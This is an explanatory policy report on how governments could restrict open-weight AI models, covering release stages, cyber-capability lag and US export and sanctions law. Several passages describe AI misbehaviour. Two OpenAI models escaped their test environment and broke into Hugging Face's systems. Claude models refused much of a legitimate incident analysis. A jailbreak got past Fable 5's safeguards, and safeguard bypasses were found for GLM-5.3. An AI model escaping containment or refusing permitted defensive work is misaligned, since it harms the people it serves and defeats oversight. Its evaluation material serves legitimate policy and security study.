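# Enforcing restrictions on open-weight AI models across borders

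## What is an open-weight model, and where could a government restrict it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Chinese developers have come to publish most of the leading open-weight models, and developers around the world build on them. Several governments now want to know whether they can restrict such models. This is difficult because the developer, the website that stores the weights, the company that runs the model and the person who uses it may be in four different countries.

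### Weights and interfaces

Most people use AI through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights of OpenAI's ChatGPT models and Anthropic's Claude stay on machines the companies control. Users send requests and receive answers, and the company can refuse or record a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

A government can restrict a closed model by giving orders to the company that runs it. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) recount in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department later reversed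 its ban on Fable 5. The order took effect because Anthropic alone controlled access to the models, and no company has that control once people have downloaded a model's weights.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can reach to files that anyone may download, use and modify. Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more, including the training code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition. This distinction hardly matters for enforcement, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

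People can either serve an open-weight model or self-host it. Serving means running the model on one's own machines so that others can use it over a network, usually for a fee. Self-hosting means running it for one's own purposes, on hardware one owns or rents.

### One model from training to use

The day after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model it had trained. A single company can do this training with a large cluster of chips, either at home or rented in a foreign data centre. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

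Developers usually publish weights in a repository, a site that stores them for download. The largest is Hugging Face, a US company with more than 3 million public models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models on both Hugging Face and its own repository, ModelScope, as Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes.

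Developers then modify the copies. The US chipmaker Nvidia published a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which stores the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs faster. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's summer figures, reported 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new repositories appearing every day. Some derived models come from public bodies. Two days after the order to Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model built on Qwen.

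Hosting companies sell access to the popular models. Many sell through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes a developer's request to a company running the chosen model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of such providers rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Low prices are a large part of the attraction. GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5.

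One end user of GLM-5.2 was Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, that they refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, and that the company then turned to Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2. So a Chinese model, in an American adaptation, helped an American company investigate a break-in by American models. A rule against GLM-5.2 could have applied at any of these stages:

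| Stage | Who acts | Where | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Its home country, or wherever it rents chips | A licence or safety tests above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run |
| First upload | The developer | Usually its home country | Permission before publication, or no publication at all (a release restriction) |
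| Repository | Hugging Face, ModelScope, smaller sites | The United States, China, elsewhere | Removal of named files, identity checks on downloaders, blocks by country |
| Copies and modified versions | Chipmakers, companies, hobbyists | Anywhere | An end to redistribution, with a definition of which descendants count |
| Commercial serving | Cloud and hosting companies | Anywhere with suitable chips | An end to service of a named model (a serving restriction), or checks on who the customers are (a know-your-customer rule) |
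| Self-hosting | Companies, universities, public bodies, individuals | Anywhere with suitable chips | A ban on possession or use, or customer checks by firms that rent out chips |
| End use | Anyone | Anywhere | Bans for particular users, such as government contractors, and penalties for harmful acts |

Going down the table, the number of people a rule must reach rises and then falls. A rule must reach one party at the upload, a handful at the repositories, and many thousands among those who copy and modify the model. The number falls again at commercial serving, where companies are easier to identify because they advertise, send invoices and have addresses. Places where most use must pass through a few companies are called chokepoints, and they attract regulators because a rule has to reach only those companies.

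### Who publishes and who uses open weights

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. Chinese models had taken the lead only in the summer of 2025.

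A download in this count is any request to the address that hosts a model file, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total every night, while a bank that downloads a large model once and runs it for a year counts once. Later totals are even harder to interpret. Zhang (2026), *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credited Qwen with more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and Fortune (2026) gave 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Lambert and Brand had counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, which at that pace would be less than a billion in six months, so the 3 billion probably covers many more files than their count did.

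Download counts are also a poor guide to the large models that worry governments most. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to Hugging Face figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

Traffic is a closer measure of actual use. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78% of all tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, though closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reported that seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers over the whole year were Chinese, and that those seven accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens. Their share was 87% in the last eight weeks. DeepSeek alone had 46% over the year.

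Other published shares for 2026 are much lower because they count different things. *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, gives a figure of about 45%. This is six named Chinese companies' share of all OpenRouter tokens in April, including tokens from closed American models. The figure of about 61%, from Graylin and Rosenwasser, is the share of Chinese open-weight models among the platform's "top models" only, which excludes less popular ones.

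The Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter can vary widely depending on which total is used. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that in the week to November 22, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens, the three American ones handled 19 trillion, and the whole platform handled 210 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore had 85% of the top nine's traffic and 53% of the platform's.

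Two similar figures measure downloads and research use rather than traffic. The Decoder reports that China accounted for 44.2% of 2025 downloads of models in their first year. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Chinese models make up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in research papers that use a single model family.

OpenRouter's traffic data excludes use through developers' own interfaces, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and self-hosted copies. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source covers all of this use, because a user can run an open model on any adequate machine. If a government banned a model, its OpenRouter traffic could fall to zero and the government still wouldn't know how many people were running it.

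### Why governments consider restrictions, and why others oppose them

The safety argument for restricting open-weight models is that users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall the file. A company that serves a closed model can screen requests on its own servers, but that screening is not part of the weights. A developer can also train refusals into the weights, but further training on a modest set of examples can remove them at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. If researchers discover a year after release that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, the developer can correct the next version, but anyone who still has a copy of the old one can keep using it.

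How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the American controls but accept that a model with the offensive cyber ability of Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed. The best open models trail the closed ones by months, so the same concern soon applies to open-weight models too.

Washington also has a commercial and strategic worry. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which open release and low prices spread Chinese AI abroad, and wide adoption then helps its makers improve it. This worry is different from the one about safety and would justify different rules. Moving paying customers elsewhere helps a government worried about market share much more than one worried about a cyberattack, since an attacker need not be a paying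 customer.

Opponents of restriction first cite its effects on competition and research. Brookings argues that rules against open weights would leave American AI in the hands of a few closed providers and let other countries lead in open models. It adds that outsiders can find flaws more easily in an open model because they can inspect it. That is true, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse their requests. But finding a flaw in a published model does not fix the copies already in circulation, which cannot be recalled.

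For many countries outside the United States and China, independence from foreign suppliers matters more. Hugging Face (2026), which has a business interest in openness, notes that governments can adapt open models to local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a Korean study which found that, of 1,845 models published by South Korean accounts between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June strengthened the case for independence, which gives these countries a reason to refuse to help enforce another country's ban.

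### Four aims

"Enforcing a restriction" can mean any of four things, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for another.

Preventing publication is the most complete restriction but also the most fragile, because a single upload can make the weights permanently public. It depends almost entirely on the state with authority over the developer. Even if that state succeeds, a developer elsewhere may publish an equivalent model. This is one form of leakage, the loss of a restriction's effect because the same or a similar model is available from another country.

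A government may settle for slowing the spread of copies. This succeeds to the extent that it reduces downloads, limits the number of convenient versions, and gives defenders more time to prepare. The government has to act quickly. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so an order that takes three months to obtain arrives after most people who wanted the file already have it.

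Ending commercial service means stopping companies from running the model for customers. It would not delete copies on private machines. Ordinary regulation is best suited to this aim, at least within one country, because these companies are visible and have something to lose. It would also affect the most people, since most users of large models have neither the chips nor the wish to run one themselves.

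Stopping determined misuse is the hardest aim and, for those who fear cyberattacks or biological weapons, the most important. Someone determined to misuse a model will break the law, pay for hardware, and use a false name and a foreign server. They need only one surviving copy of the model, in any country, and the chips to run it.

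## What can one country achieve if others keep releasing?

A national ban on release can be pointless if a developer abroad can publish an equivalent model. In other cases, the ban delays access to such a model by a few months, and how much that helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

### The leakage argument

Take one capability, for instance the ability to write a working attack on a web browser. Let T_restrained be the date when the restricted developer would have published a model that has it, and let T_other be the earliest date when anyone outside the restriction publishes one. Without the restriction, the capability becomes available worldwide on the earlier of these two dates. With it, the world waits until T_other. The restriction therefore buys:

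delay = max(0, T_other − T_restrained)

If a country stops the release of a model due on January 1, and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent on July 1, the ban has delayed access to such a model by six months. If the foreign model had come out the previous November, the ban would have caused no delay. A rule that only postpones publication, say for a two-month safety review, delays access by two months or by the time until the foreign release, whichever is shorter.

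When several countries restrict together, the strongest developer outside the group sets T_other. Suppose a coalition includes all the leading developers, and the best developer in country C is nine months behind them and the best in country D is fifteen months behind. The coalition's delay is nine months. Persuading C to join would add six months, but persuading D would add nothing while C stays out.

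Recent releases show that China could delay open-weight models longer by acting alone than the United States could. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 when it came out on December 1, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had already been released on November 4 and scored 337, so an American order against Ergo would not have delayed the release of that level of general capability. The paper puts the leading Chinese and American open models about three months apart, which is roughly how long Beijing alone could delay models at the leading Chinese level if it stopped all its developers from releasing them.

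The formula treats T_other as fixed, but in practice a restriction can change it. Developers study each other's published weights and train on each other's outputs, so withholding a leading model may slow the followers too. But Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that limits on American open models would not slow Chinese progress and would send governments, universities and startups to Chinese models instead. If those users improve the models they adopt, the next equivalent model could arrive sooner.

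### How far open models trail closed ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, though no law requires it. The gap between closed and open models therefore indicates how long the world has after a capability first appears before anyone can download a model that has it.

Raschka measures the lag between closed and open models by counting back from the day an open model's weights came out to the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the figure had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for the leakage argument because that is how long people had to wait for open weights that matched the closed model.

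Other groups use different tests to estimate how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla used the length of tasks that models can finish. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains and later assessed GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Two estimates cover only hacking skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

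| Source | Open models compared | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models from January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open models to September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General suite | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains | About 8 months |
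| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in general | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months behind across CAISI's five domains. Open models look better on public benchmarks than on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, though that should help closed models too. All these estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

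AISI's work gives the most detail on cyber. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst might manage and others of which need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. AISI also ran a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

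Price also matters, because a capability that arrives late can still spread quickly if it is cheap. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others.

The lag between open and closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at between six and ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, and saw it narrow after that. But it warned that the closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made one of the largest jumps it had recorded, and that its results could not show whether open models would repeat it. A government planning around cyber risk in late 2026 could reasonably assume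 a lag of four to seven months, with a real chance of less.

### Eleven days to stop Kimi K3

Governments are unlikely to get much more warning of an open-weight release than Moonshot AI gave for Kimi K3. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released the model as a hosted service and announced that the weights would follow by July 27. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the model beat every rival on a leaderboard for designing web pages and other user interfaces. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still let a company publish the weights of a model this capable. Moonshot could have changed its mind in the eleven days after the announcement, but it uploaded the full weights on July 27.

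The British and American institutes used the interval to test the model together and published their results on July 23. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The first was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine, on any of the vulnerabilities. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

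In the second test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack once. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well below the frontier but could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in.

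These figures are preliminary. The overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a real one. The institutes also switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to compare what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

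The measurement was quick, but it did not inform any decision to allow or block the release. The US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights, according to Cheung and Wang, and no authority over Moonshot. The Chinese government had that authority but chose not to use it, because open models suit its commercial and diplomatic aims.

The political debate relied on a different view of the model's abilities. Writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, Elly Rostoum claimed in August that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's most advanced system. The official tests had found no such match in exploit development, the ability that most worries security agencies. The White House reportedly proposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter against it, and OpenAI joined them days later. Anthropic also opposed the ban but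 wanted compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever its developer was based. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Eleven days would have been tight even for a government with the power to block a release. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 took until July 8, 22 days after the date CAISI gives for the open-weight release. Testing before publication therefore needs either early access to the model or a developer willing to wait. Z.ai waited with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged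 it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

### How fast copies spread: LLaMA in 2023

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how little a government or a company can do once a model's weights are public. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On March 3 someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest version of LLaMA on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices and got some links removed, but it could not delete the copies on people's machines.

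Meta's access rules thus delayed public availability by one week. A leak has the same effect in the formula as a release by a foreign rival, so T_other has to include the date when the restricted developer's own weights might leak. Copies also remain available long afterward. *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture (Lambert, 2026), puts LLaMA first in a timeline of important open-weight models, with a link to an unofficial copy on Hugging Face.

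Today's leading models are harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than forty times as many as the largest LLaMA, which means far fewer people can run it at home. Its size limits casual use much more than it limits who can keep a copy.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to a limited group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

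Z.ai then published GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. But CAISI also examined GLM-5.3 in September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

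The delay was real, and defenders used it. It is less clear whether it was long enough, because finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied this gap in the Firefox browser, whose makers publish security fixes before shipping them in an update. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. A faster update process might have protected Firefox users better than another month without GLM-5.3.

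The work is also large compared with the time available. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in PHP and GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) revisited his own support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* His best guess was that the disclosures reflected a growing effort to patch the internet, which strained the people doing it but was more or less how the system ought to work. He also expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The disclosures do not show how many of the vulnerabilities attackers found first, or whether they used open models to find them.

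### When equivalent models are not equivalent

The leakage argument depends heavily on what counts as an "equivalent" model. General indexes average over many skills, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in the skill a government fears. For example, Kimi K3 led the world in one kind of coding but failed on all 41 vulnerabilities at the stage that matters most for an attack. If a model is uniquely good at something dangerous, T_other for that ability may be much later than the general gap suggests, and restricting that model alone could achieve a lot.

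GLM-5.3 was arguably such a case for a few weeks. The best open model in the joint July tests was Kimi K3, so when Z.ai was deciding whether to publish in August, no open model that the two institutes had tested could replace GLM-5.3 for building complete attacks. China, unlike the United States, could have gained time by acting alone. There may be other cases in biology, but they can't be inferred from the cyber results, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figures.

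A national ban may not change the date when a capability becomes available from other countries (T_other), but it may still reduce the number of people who use it by removing the model from most offices. It can also slow careless misuse, but it does little to stop someone who already has the weights and suitable chips.

The need for chips gives only limited protection, though some people in the industry think it is enough. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, since most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten Chinese national security. That may be true of a campaign against a whole country, but the need for chips does little to prevent single attacks, given the low price of the Firefox ones. The protection is also temporary, as Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for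 consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

### Do only the law-abiding pay?

Critics of restriction reply that honest users give up the model while criminals download it anyway. Saxe (2026) makes this case for cybersecurity in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that attackers already have open models only a few months behind the best closed ones. They can remove the safety training and add training of their own, which makes an open model more useful to them than a closed one whose owner watches for abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to help with deceptive messages for several years without transforming how attackers work. On this view, wide access helps defenders more than attackers,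 and restrictions remove that advantage.

Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 after the July break-in fits Saxe's argument well. But he wrote on July 1, before GLM-5.3 and the October disclosures. His argument also assumes that defenders adopt the tools faster than attackers do, and the Firefox results show that even when a defender finds and fixes a flaw promptly, attackers may be able to exploit it before users receive the fix.

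Much of a restriction's effect depends on whether it starts before or after the weights are published. Critics are largely right about determined misuse when it starts afterward, because an attacker keeps the file while a hospital or small security firm that obeys the law loses it. Before publication, nobody outside the developer has the file, so criminals have to wait along with everyone else, unless the weights leak or someone abroad publishes an equivalent. Honest users also go without a useful tool during the delay. It gives them a chance to repair their systems before attackers get the model, but only if someone gives defenders access to a comparable one in the meantime.

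## Which US laws reach weights published at home or abroad?

No federal statute deals specifically with publishing model weights. An administration that wanted to stop a release would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for dual-use exports, sanctions and foreign technology. Those laws give it real power over weights a developer keeps private and over American companies that trade with a foreign developer, but much less over weights anyone can download, because export and sanctions law both exempt certain kinds of public information.

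| Power | Usual target | Weights published in the US | Weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | Goods, software and technology leaving the country | Exempt once public | Exempt once public, and no power over imports |
| Entity List | American supplies to a named foreign firm | No effect | Can cut off the developer's supplies but not the downloads |
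| Sanctions (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | Dealings with foreign persons and countries | Little effect | Can block payments and services, with an exemption for informational materials |
| Foreign technology rules (Executive Order 13873, 2019) | Technology from foreign adversaries | No effect | Might stop companies from supplying a model, though the same exemption may apply |
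| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | Can ban official use | Can ban official use |

### Export controls and published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes this system alongside two others, the Treasury's sanctions and the State Department's licensing of weapons exports. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or what they will do with it.

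The rules cover software and technical information as well as goods. Emailing a controlled design to an engineer in Germany is an export. Showing it to a German engineer in Texas can also be an export, because the regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

Under section 734.7 of the regulations, software or technology counts as published, and is no longer subject to export controls, once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. GLM-5.2's weights clearly qualify because they are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, so BIS could not use its ordinary rules to control them, even when the copy is on an American server. A model whose licence limits redistribution would be a harder case.

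BIS could narrow this exclusion by amending its own regulations, which already make exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. A similar exception for dangerous weights would give the government a rule to enforce before an American developer's first upload, while the developer still controls the file, but it would not stop a developer in Beijing from uploading weights.

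The 2018 act also requires agencies, before they control an emerging technology, to consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean applies these factors to AI and concludes that many software controls would be ineffective. She thinks this is why agencies have imposed so few.

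### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in January 2025, in a rule called the Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and required a licence to send them to most countries. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download an equivalent for free. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled.

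Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* links the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered open models and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The article also argues that to control exports of an open model, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it, which would end open access. Even then, a foreign buyer could get the file through an intermediary or steal it.

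On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS was not enforcing the 4E091 licence requirements in June 2026, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A future administration could revive the requirements to keep American companies' private weights from leaving the country, but they would not cover open models unless it also changed the exemption.

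### The Entity List

BIS uses the Entity List to cut named foreign organisations off from American supplies. A US company needs a licence, which is hard to get, before it can send a listed firm anything the export regulations cover. The list restricts only what goes to the firm, so it does not forbid Americans from downloading the firm's weights.

BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Nvidia and Hugging Face both used GLM-5.2. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips for its next model, but that is a slow and uncertain way to prevent a release.

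The government has nonetheless treated listing DeepSeek as a serious step. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By mid-July 2026, BIS had added no companies since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures that S&P Global (2026) cites.

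### Sanctions and the Kaspersky ban

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. This power is in some ways broader than export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. Sanctions on a Chinese developer could stop American companies from paying for its API or contracting to host its models.

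Sanctions on a foreign developer under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act might not stop anyone from downloading its weights. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news, whatever their format. The Treasury reads the amendment as protecting works that already exist in finished form. A weights file is finished in that sense, but it is unsettled whether billions of numbers count as informational material. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a separate statute aimed at the app.

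Executive Order 13873, which rests on the same emergency act, covers technology coming into the country. It lets Commerce prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. Commerce issued its first ban under the order in June 2024, against the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky. The company had to stop new US sales on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29. Existing customers could keep the software at their own risk.

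The Kaspersky ban had a strong effect because antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates and Kaspersky sold through a US subsidiary and resellers. But a downloaded model keeps working without contact with its developer. A similar order against DeepSeek might stop American cloud companies from serving its models, but a company that challenged the order could invoke the Berman Amendment.

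### The June 2026 directive

The US government's most forceful use of export law against AI models targeted two closed American ones, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026, soon after their release, officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie writes that the information came from a researcher at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

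On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company then needed an individual licence before sharing either of two models with a foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees.

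The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One of the regulations cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

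Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It also disputed the reason for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Sacks said the same jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

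The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and extended that permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

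Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the episode in July. He said the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and that no such review was required. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An American developer planning an open release has reason to take that seriously, because a letter could arrive the day before the upload and delay it, even if the letter would not survive in court.

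### Whether access to a model is an export

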